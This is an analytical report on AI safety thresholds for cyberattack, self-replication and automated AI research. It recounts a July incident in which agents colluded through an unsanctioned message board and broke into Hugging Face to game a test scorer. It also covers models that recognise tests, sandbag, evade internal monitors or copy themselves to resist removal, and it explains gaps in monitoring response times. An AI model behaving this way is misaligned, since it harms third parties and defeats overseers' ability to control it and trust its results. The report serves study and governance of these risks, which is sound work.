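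Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original task set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, most of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems that companies train their models on. One or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Training on similar tasks does make a model better at them, but the horizon then overstates its ability at other tasks.

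### Tests unlike real work

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether anyone would want it. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code that agents wrote for a popular benchmark, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the automatic tests. METR's November update tried to measure work that requires more judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for METR's own use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. There are still too few such tasks to say how fast models are improving.

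*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on records from OpenAI's own researchers. Agents finished, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. They failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these records and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about current AI. Naam estimates that the real work tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

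The gap is real, but those multiples probably exaggerate it. Naam compares the companies' records with horizons inferred from a different index of model ability rather than with METR's direct measurements. The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. At close to 50% instead of 80%, OpenAI's agents manage two to four hours of real work, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks, a gap of ten to twenty times. Some of the tasks that staff hand over may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam considers.

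Figures from ordinary use also measure only what busy employees get out of a model, which may be much less than a determined attacker could. A developer could reasonably use them to estimate how much AI is speeding up its research, but not to rule out a dangerous ability.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined this for METR in November 2026, using 19 alignment tests, which measure how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

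A model's ability to recognise tests most directly undermines tests of alignment, since the model can behave well while the test lasts. A capability test can still be reliable, because a model that knows it is being tested may still do its best. The result becomes unreliable if the model also has a reason to do badly, for instance because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model's failure on a test is the best evidence for ruling a capability out, and sandbagging could make that evidence worthless.

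Testers have some protection against models that hide their abilities. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, and Anthropic made Mythos 5.1's reasoning visible, so METR could look for signs that a model was holding back. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Testers would also be suspicious of a model that suddenly did worse than its predecessors, or much worse in tests than in its daily work. The comparison with daily work is probably the hardest for a model to evade, because the model would have to stop using the ability there too. But it only covers abilities that people ask for in ordinary use, which would rarely include attacking a power grid.

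## Thresholds for agents that carry out cyberattacks unaided

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time any of its models had reached any Critical threshold. The definition of this threshold depends partly on how much help the model needs from a person.

### What the thresholds require of people

OpenAI's 2025 framework describes two ways for a model to reach each cyber threshold. Much of the wording concerns exploits, which are working methods for taking advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

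| Threshold | What the model can do | Wording about human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| High, by running operations | Conduct cyber operations from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets | "automating" |
| High, by finding flaws | Discover and exploit flaws that matter in real operations | "automating" |
| Critical, by finding flaws | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems | "without human intervention" |
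| Critical, by running attacks | Devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets | "given only a high level desired goal" |

Automation is already central to the High threshold, because skilled labour is one of the main limits on how many attacks a criminal can run. The Critical threshold adds harder targets and new methods, and allows less human help. A model can reach it just by building the exploits, without attacking anyone.

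Taken literally, "without human intervention" is very strict. Suppose an agent spends four days building an exploit for a hospital's operating system, and an engineer steps in once, for five minutes, to tell it to abandon a dead end. The agent would fail this condition but satisfy the looser wording in OpenAI's September summary of the same threshold, "without a person guiding each step". A borderline model could therefore meet the threshold under one wording but not the other. The looser wording is a better guide to the danger, because five minutes of work is a negligible burden for an attacker.

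Both thresholds measure what a model can do once someone has given it tools, whether or not it chooses its own goals. They therefore apply equally to an agent working for an extortionist and to one that attacks on its own initiative.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same wording for its top cyberattack tier as the Critical threshold, although it addresses harms of $1 billion and the 2025 framework addresses harms of hundreds of billions. OpenAI therefore can't have derived the wording from a specific amount of damage. The wording describes a kind of ability that experts consider dangerous, and how much harm would follow is a separate judgement.

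### Long-range autonomy

A model might be able to build an exploit but lose track of a campaign that takes weeks. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to keep working without direction for long enough to realize a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. This includes the ability to deceive people when the plan requires it.

OpenAI made long-range autonomy a Research Category because the threat models were immature, and it is hard to write a threat model for an ability that isn't tied to a particular harm. An agent that can work alone for a month could use that ability to commit fraud or to manage a payroll. OpenAI also uses Research Categories for abilities that cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers, and it mentions such a case in its High cyber threshold. A model with both cyber skill and long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's isolation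 and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no level of long-range autonomy that triggers a response by itself. Instead, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers specific safeguards against misalignment. At the High level, OpenAI requires them for "large-scale internal deployment". The critique also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

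In that report, OpenAI can hardly argue that a model at the Critical cyber threshold is safe because it lacks autonomy, since the model reached the threshold by doing difficult technical work without help. OpenAI has to base its safety case on alignment, oversight or limited access instead.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separates these risks more sharply. It assesses cyberattack as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and harmful manipulation, and covers loss of control in a separate chapter. The cyber chapter assesses the model against a Critical Capability Level. The chapters on weapons and loss of control also assess it against the lower Tracked Capability Levels.

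Google's division makes it easier to match safeguards to causes, but an agent needs the same skills whether or not a criminal directs the attack. Assessors who find strong cyber abilities in the misuse chapter must therefore also apply that result in the chapter on loss of control, whereas OpenAI's threshold calls for safeguards against both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, as it explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face.

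The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 26, 2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

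ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, in which the flaw the agents were supposed to use could not be exploited. The agents responded by looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Solutions would have been of little use to agents already confident that their tasks were impossible.

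The agents had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required, but they expected it to check how they had obtained them. METR believes that OpenAI had never implemented this check. If so, the agents attacked a company to get around a check that did not exist. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the other agents.

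METR's evidence has limits. Because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports that no important redactions went unexplained. The investigation's scope excluded the extent of the damage and any attacks on other targets. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

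Other companies had similar incidents around the same time. Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system, also because of a misconfigured test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website.

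### How Astra reached the Critical threshold

OpenAI says Astra, a different model, had no part in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI announced that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was at that level.

OpenAI's case for the designation began with ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, on which Astra scored 100%. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

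This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. The evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems is weaker, because the announcement describes only a browser and an operating system in detail and reports no test of a complete attack on an organisation. OpenAI also calls the browser and operating-system tests "expert-led" but does not explain how much the experts did, and the threshold depends on that. The designation was still sensible, because flaws in a widely used browser or operating system can expose many organisations at once.

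### What OpenAI paused and what it continued

OpenAI had committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it paused only some of its work.

| Period in 2026 | Paused | Continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Some research, once it met new controls |
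| From August 7 | Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Astra work that did, with monitoring of every agentic use |
| As of August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many Astra and cyber workloads | Smaller training runs and tests |
| From August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run that OpenAI had been holding back |

Whether this counts as a halt depends partly on when the duty began. If it began with the formal designation on September 1, OpenAI had restarted its large training run four days earlier and did not stop it again. If it began on August 7, which fits OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, then all development of Astra should have stopped until the safeguards were specified. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that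 OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, as its framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

OpenAI could reasonably defend its conduct by arguing that the stricter controls of August 7 were the safeguards the rule requires. Much of the danger during development comes from running a capable model where it can reach other systems, so stopping only the insecure work makes sense. Some of the work that continued was also meant to test the safeguards.

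The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI decided for itself what the Critical standard was while the work continued. On August 18 OpenAI said that over the previous weeks it had defined stronger security requirements and started to implement them. The framework contained no Critical standard to compare them with. If a company can write the standard in the same month it has to meet it, the rule guarantees that the company will add safeguards, but not that they will be good enough.

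It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, while Forlini reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The clearest effects of the threshold are the restrictions on Astra that OpenAI announced on August 7.

Those restrictions and the wider changes were expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concerning action. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent can take hundreds of actions in that hour, so the arrangement is better at stopping a campaign that lasts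 for days, as the Hugging Face attack did, than a single harmful act.

### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. Its framework allows it to release a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI argued that it had dealt with both ways the harm could occur.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI also uses automated classifiers, monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky.

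OpenAI also limited access, though mostly to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities rather than to the model itself. A limited set of organisations received Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the delay was meant to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities. The longer-lasting restriction is that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing demonstration exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, while a small group of testers gets fuller access.

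This arrangement lets defenders use the model without giving every customer the same abilities. Because the public and restricted versions are built on the same model, preventing misuse depends heavily on the refusals and on choosing the right testers.

OpenAI built a misalignment test based on the July incident. It gave models very hard or impossible ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another simulation, which used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

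OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in this evidence. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers asked it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. This caution matters for the simulated break-in because it was modelled on a famous incident, so Astra may have recognised it as a test.

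On balance, the evidence supports the claim that Astra is safer to run than Sol would be with the same abilities, but it doesn't show how much risk remains. OpenAI also said that, judging from later tests, the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the July incident. This gives customers some reassurance, but the incident happened in a research environment where those safeguards weren't in use.

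### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web reports that outside organisations would take part, and that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

In the meantime, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards it uses during research, internal use and public release. These documents tell outsiders more about what OpenAI does now, but they don't replace the missing standard. Until the rewrite appears, the 2025 rule on halting still applies to the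 next model that reaches the Critical level.

### Whether the break-in was severe harm

Judged by what is publicly known, the Hugging Face attack was far too small to meet the main definitions of severe harm. Nobody has reported any deaths. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack. Even the higher figure is only 1.5% of California's billion-dollar threshold, and it covers OpenAI's spending rather than the victims' losses, which could be larger. Those losses would have to reach $1 billion to meet California's threshold and hundreds of billions to meet OpenAI's own definition.

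The agents' conduct comes much closer. California's law covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what happened. Meta treats the failure of a control mechanism as a catastrophic outcome in itself, so its approach might give the incident more weight. But The Next Web reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities, and it is debatable whether a control that was not in use can count as having failed.

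One response is that the thresholds worked. When the attack happened, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and had not designated any model as Critical, and the harm was well below the threshold for severe harm. A framework for preventing catastrophes should not be expected to prevent every break-in.

That response would be more convincing if the agents' limited abilities had kept the harm small. METR's finding about motive suggests that the harm stayed small because of what the agents wanted. They gained the ability to run commands on a major AI company's servers, and they wanted to use it to get information about a test. Agents with the same skills and access but a more destructive aim might have done much more damage. METR did not investigate whether these agents would have been willing to cause such damage.

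The models may also have been closer to the Critical threshold than their ratings suggested. A model meets this threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The agents received a goal, decided for themselves to attack a real company, Hugging Face, and succeeded. Whether that qualifies depends on how well protected Hugging Face was, how new the strategy was, and whether what 700 agents achieved together counts as something "a model" can do. METR found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, partly because some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. A test that runs one agent at a time would not show what agents can achieve as a group.

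The timing of the safeguards was also a problem. The protection against misalignment that OpenAI requires at the High level applies to large-scale internal deployment. Tens of thousands of agents are certainly large-scale, but they were taking a test, which a company could reasonably say is not deployment. The test also needed weaker safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack reveals little about how well it can. Testing whether the models were dangerous therefore gave them an opportunity to do harm and, with the impossible tasks, a reason to do it.

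OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Sol is rated High, so the requirement covers models in development that have not reached the Critical threshold.

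## Thresholds for agents that copy and sustain themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. An agent that had copied itself onto other people's machines and could pay for more would be much harder to stop. METR named this ability autonomous replication and adaptation, and the first safety frameworks treated it as the typical danger of an autonomous system. OpenAI and Anthropic have since stopped using it as a threshold, although agents have become much better at it.

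### The parts of replication

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), written for METR, defined an agent's ability to copy and sustain itself. An agent has this ability to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and recognise when a plan has failed and try another. Later evaluators added obtaining the weights and keeping the copies running.

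| Part | What the agent needs | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up its model | The developer's security, if the model is private |
| Money and computing power | An income and a willing landlord, or a machine it can break into | Identity checks, payment controls, the target's defences |
| Installation | A working copy of the model and scaffold | Unsuitable hardware, failed transfers |
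| Persistence | Copies that outlast restarts and removals | An owner or cloud company that notices |
| Adaptation | A new approach when the old one stops working | Defenders who change faster than it does |

Kinniment and colleagues left the theft of model weights out of their definition because they wanted to know how severe the harm could be if the weights had already leaked. Theft is also unnecessary with an open model, since anyone can download its weights.

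The cost of renting processors may not be much of an obstacle either. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, used open models small enough to run on a single rented processor at $1 to $2 an hour. At that rate, each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent.

### Why the first frameworks started here

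Replication was a practical threshold for the first frameworks because developers could test for it without first deciding what an agent would do with its freedom. It also seemed a convenient upper limit, since an agent that can't keep itself running for a week probably can't manage a long attack without help. Ruling out replication would therefore rule out many other threats. An early proposal, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, offered it as a tentative danger threshold and asked readers whether the corresponding tasks would give warning too early or too late.

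Companies adapted the idea. Anthropic's version gave more weight to exploiting software flaws and deceiving people, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Anthropic's first policy treated a 50% success rate on a list of autonomy tasks as an early sign of a model's ability to copy and sustain itself.

Copying does no damage by itself. A hundred agents that write advertisements and pay their server bills are a nuisance at most. Replication causes severe harm only if there are a great many copies, something directs them toward a harmful end, and attempts to shut them down fail.

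If each copy stole $2,000 a day, a hundred copies would take $73 million in a year, far below California's $1 billion threshold. At that rate, a million copies would take $2 billion a day and reach OpenAI's $200 billion threshold in 100 days. They would also need about a million high-end processors, and someone would notice that these were missing. If the cloud companies could close every account within a day, the loss would stop at $2 billion.

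Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that even "low-tech" crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm if large populations of agents committed them, and that the copies might use their income to improve themselves. An agent could pursue a harmful goal because a criminal instructed it to or because it was misaligned. OpenAI's definition covers both cases and requires the copies' illegal activities to add up to severe harm.

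### What the tests have found

METR's 2023 test is now mainly of historical interest. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target. When an agent refused, a person rewrote the refusal as agreement so that the test measured ability rather than willingness.

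Kinniment and colleagues made every task easier than replication, so that failing one would suggest an agent could not replicate. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing attempt, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name as the target. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

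RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, splits replication into 20 groups of tasks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, in which they obtain money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on the computers they had obtained and to keep their access.

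Those scores are for separate tasks, but a real agent would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Air and colleagues cite a higher RepliBench figure, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better than even odds of success on 15 of the 20 groups. But it had ten attempts at each task, and an agent that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts has even odds of succeeding at least once in ten.

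Air and colleagues combined the stages in their own experiment, published in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a nearby server, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy. Results from six models from two companies show how quickly this ability has grown.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
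| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Most of the recent improvement was in installation, the stage where the AI Security Institute had found models weak. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in every run that it didn't refuse, but it usually failed to get the copy working. Opus 4.6 mostly solved that problem three months later. These agents copied an open model called Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. A small version of Qwen that copied itself matched GPT-5.4's 33%.

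In one demonstration, the small Qwen model spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine and launched its successor, with no human help after the first instruction. Such chains were unreliable. In another set of 32 runs, Air and colleagues had a larger Qwen model start the next attack itself, and it produced a working copy in 2 of them.

### Copying in a laboratory and surviving outside it

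The servers in that experiment were very easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and the right hardware, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think that finding powerful, reachable and vulnerable servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step.

A test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory comes a little closer to measuring survival. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran agents as a service on a group of computers and told them to keep the service available while an automated process kept removing copies of it. Of 21 model variants, 18 launched at least one extra copy in some runs. The task required setting up a separate service that the process left alone, and only seven variants ever did so. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 70% of runs, while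 many others kept adding copies that the process then removed.

This is weak evidence about survival. The agents were allowed to create copies, and the process removed them on a schedule and never searched for the new service. All the models were also from mid-2025 or earlier. The results don't show that the agents wanted to survive either, because a good administrator with the same instructions would also have moved the service.

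Real defenders would search for the copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) proposes that a population of agents persists if it creates copies faster than defenders remove them. For example, suppose each copy makes a new one every 20 days on average, and defenders remove each copy after 10 days. Each copy then makes an average of 0.5 new copies before it is removed, so a population of 100 produces about 100 more before it dies out. If removal takes 40 days, each copy makes an average of two, and the population doubles about every 28 days until it runs out of machines.

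Published tests can't settle whether agents would copy themselves faster than defenders could detect them, because nobody has measured either rate in the real world. Air and colleagues' figures seem to favour the agents, since a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But the copying time leaves out the search for the next target, which could take weeks or fail. The ten days come from ordinary intrusions, and a stolen processor running a large model at full load is easier to notice than most of those. Defenders would also get faster once they had studied one copy, because the others would behave much like it.

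Replication tests provide even less evidence about whether an agent would try to copy itself. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model could replicate in reality or that it would try to unprompted. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes tests at Fudan University in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", which comes close to asking for the behaviour.

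### How replication lost its place

Anthropic first made replication a trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company reduced replication to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards in October 2024, then removed it from the thresholds in February 2026. Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

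OpenAI moved replication to its Research Categories in 2025 because it considered the threat model not "sufficiently mature", so a model's ability to replicate itself no longer delays its release. METR, which had proposed the idea, has also shifted its attention. The guidance in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research.

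Self-replication and loss of control remain concerns. Liu and colleagues in Shanghai still treat self-replication as one of five main risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts the inability to shut down a model as loss of control, and California's law similarly covers a model that evades its developer. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in October 2026 that self-replicating AI would arrive soon.

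The best argument for the demotion is that other dangerous capabilities appear first. An agent that could survive against alert defenders would need to be very good at breaking into computers or deceiving people, and a developer should detect those skills when assessing other risks. Events so far are consistent with this, since OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, while the published replication tests still use undefended servers. Agents can also become numerous without escaping, as when OpenAI itself started the tens of thousands in its July test.

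An escaped agent would also be at a disadvantage. It would have to stay hidden, pay for or steal every processor it used, and compete with companies that own far more of them. The most capable models need specialised hardware, so defenders would have fewer places to search.

The opposing argument is that replication removes the last means of correcting other dangers, even if it causes little harm itself. A developer can pause an agent, cut its access, retrain it or delete it, but only on machines the developer controls. Once copies are running elsewhere, a fault that would have been temporary may become permanent. Kinniment and colleagues made a related point in 2023, that it becomes much harder to put any limit on what a system might do once it can replicate.

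Open models also weaken the claim that other dangers come first. The small Qwen model is far from the best at cyberattack, yet it can already copy itself between poorly defended machines. A criminal could rent the first servers and step in whenever the agent got stuck. A threshold that requires full autonomy would therefore miss a danger that might begin well before any agent could operate without help.

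OpenAI's decision was reasonable in April 2025, when evaluators could test only parts of the process, but it is harder to defend now. Replication may still not need its own threshold, but a model with strong cyber skills should have tighter safeguards if it could also keep running after its developer decided to stop it.

### What would make it a tracked danger again

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to work on threat models and tests for the Research Categories. The framework's possible response to replication is to make it a Tracked Category, but no score or event is specified that would trigger the change. OpenAI reviews the evidence periodically, and replication would have to meet the five criteria that apply to every Tracked Category.

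| Criterion | Where replication stands |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a demonstrated path to copying, but only an argued one from copying to severe harm |
| Measurable | Testers can measure copying from start to finish, but not yet survival against defenders |
| Severe | Depends on the number of copies and what they do |
| Net new | Computer worms spread long before 2021, but they could not work out a fresh way into each machine |
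| Instantaneous or irremediable | Depends on whether defenders could remove the copies |

Bonifacic considers the threat less novel than it seems, so even "net new" is open to dispute. OpenAI's definition may be a larger obstacle, because it excludes replication that also uses abilities from the Tracked Categories. An agent that breaks into servers to copy itself uses a cyber ability, so the definition arguably excludes Air and colleagues' experiment, the most complete test so far. It would then cover only agents that rent machines with money they have earned or obtained by fraud. If agents learn to spread by hacking before they can do this, OpenAI could count each advance under cybersecurity and never have to move replication back to the Tracked Categories.

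## Thresholds for agents that automate AI research

An agent that never leaves its developer's computers can still hasten other dangers by helping to build later models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who build them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without humans driving each step.

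### How faster research could lead to severe harm

Writing a better training algorithm injures nobody. Developers worry about it because of what might follow:

1. Agents do enough research work to speed up AI progress.
2. Dangerous abilities, such as unaided cyberattack, therefore arrive sooner.
3. The safeguards against those abilities take about as long to build as before.
4. For a while the abilities exist without adequate safeguards, and a criminal or a misaligned system uses them.

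Suppose a developer normally sees the first signs of a dangerous ability 18 months before it arrives and needs 12 months to prepare safeguards, which leaves six months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, the developer gets nine months' warning and the safeguards come three months late. At five times the speed, it gets 3.6 months' warning and the safeguards come more than eight months late.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives this as a reason for its threshold and adds that fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power. The threshold also covers research in other fields, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which probably suits AI systems best and is easier to assess.

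The third step can be challenged because building safeguards is also research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If work on safeguards also doubled in speed, the developer in the example would need only six months and would still be ready in time. Agents could plausibly write monitoring software and run tests twice as fast, but they could do less to speed up legislation or persuade thousands of hospitals to update their computers.

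In the same post, from September 6, 2026, OpenAI wrote that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination that day in *An Alien Mind*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

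### What could hold progress back

The first step also has weaknesses. Adding a thousand agents to a research team does not give a company more processors for experiments, and running the agents takes up some of the processors it already has. A three-month training run still takes three months when an agent designs it.

Fortune reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter in June 2026 as before 2025. A generous estimate is that coding now takes an eighth of the time. If coding used to fill 40% of a research project, and the rest was spent waiting for experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to do next, the project now takes 60% + 5% = 65% as long, so research moves about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only 1.67 times as fast.

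Similarly, OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't match its figures for code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. As of September, people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

But agents might raise the 1.67 limit by designing smaller experiments, abandoning hopeless ones early or making the training software more efficient, so that the same processors can run more experiments.

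Diminishing returns are harder to avoid, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose agents do all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them on the same processors. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though no step waits on a human. Progress accelerates only if this factor is below two, and it is uncertain whether that is true of AI research.

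These objections weaken the case for a runaway acceleration more than the case for a threshold. If research moved 1.5 times as fast and progress sped up equally, the developer's 18 months of warning would shrink to about 12, eliminating its six-month margin.

### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI's two levels come from its 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google's come from the version of its framework that Flynn and colleagues introduced in September 2025.

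| Developer and level | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either a superhuman research agent, or a generation of model progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
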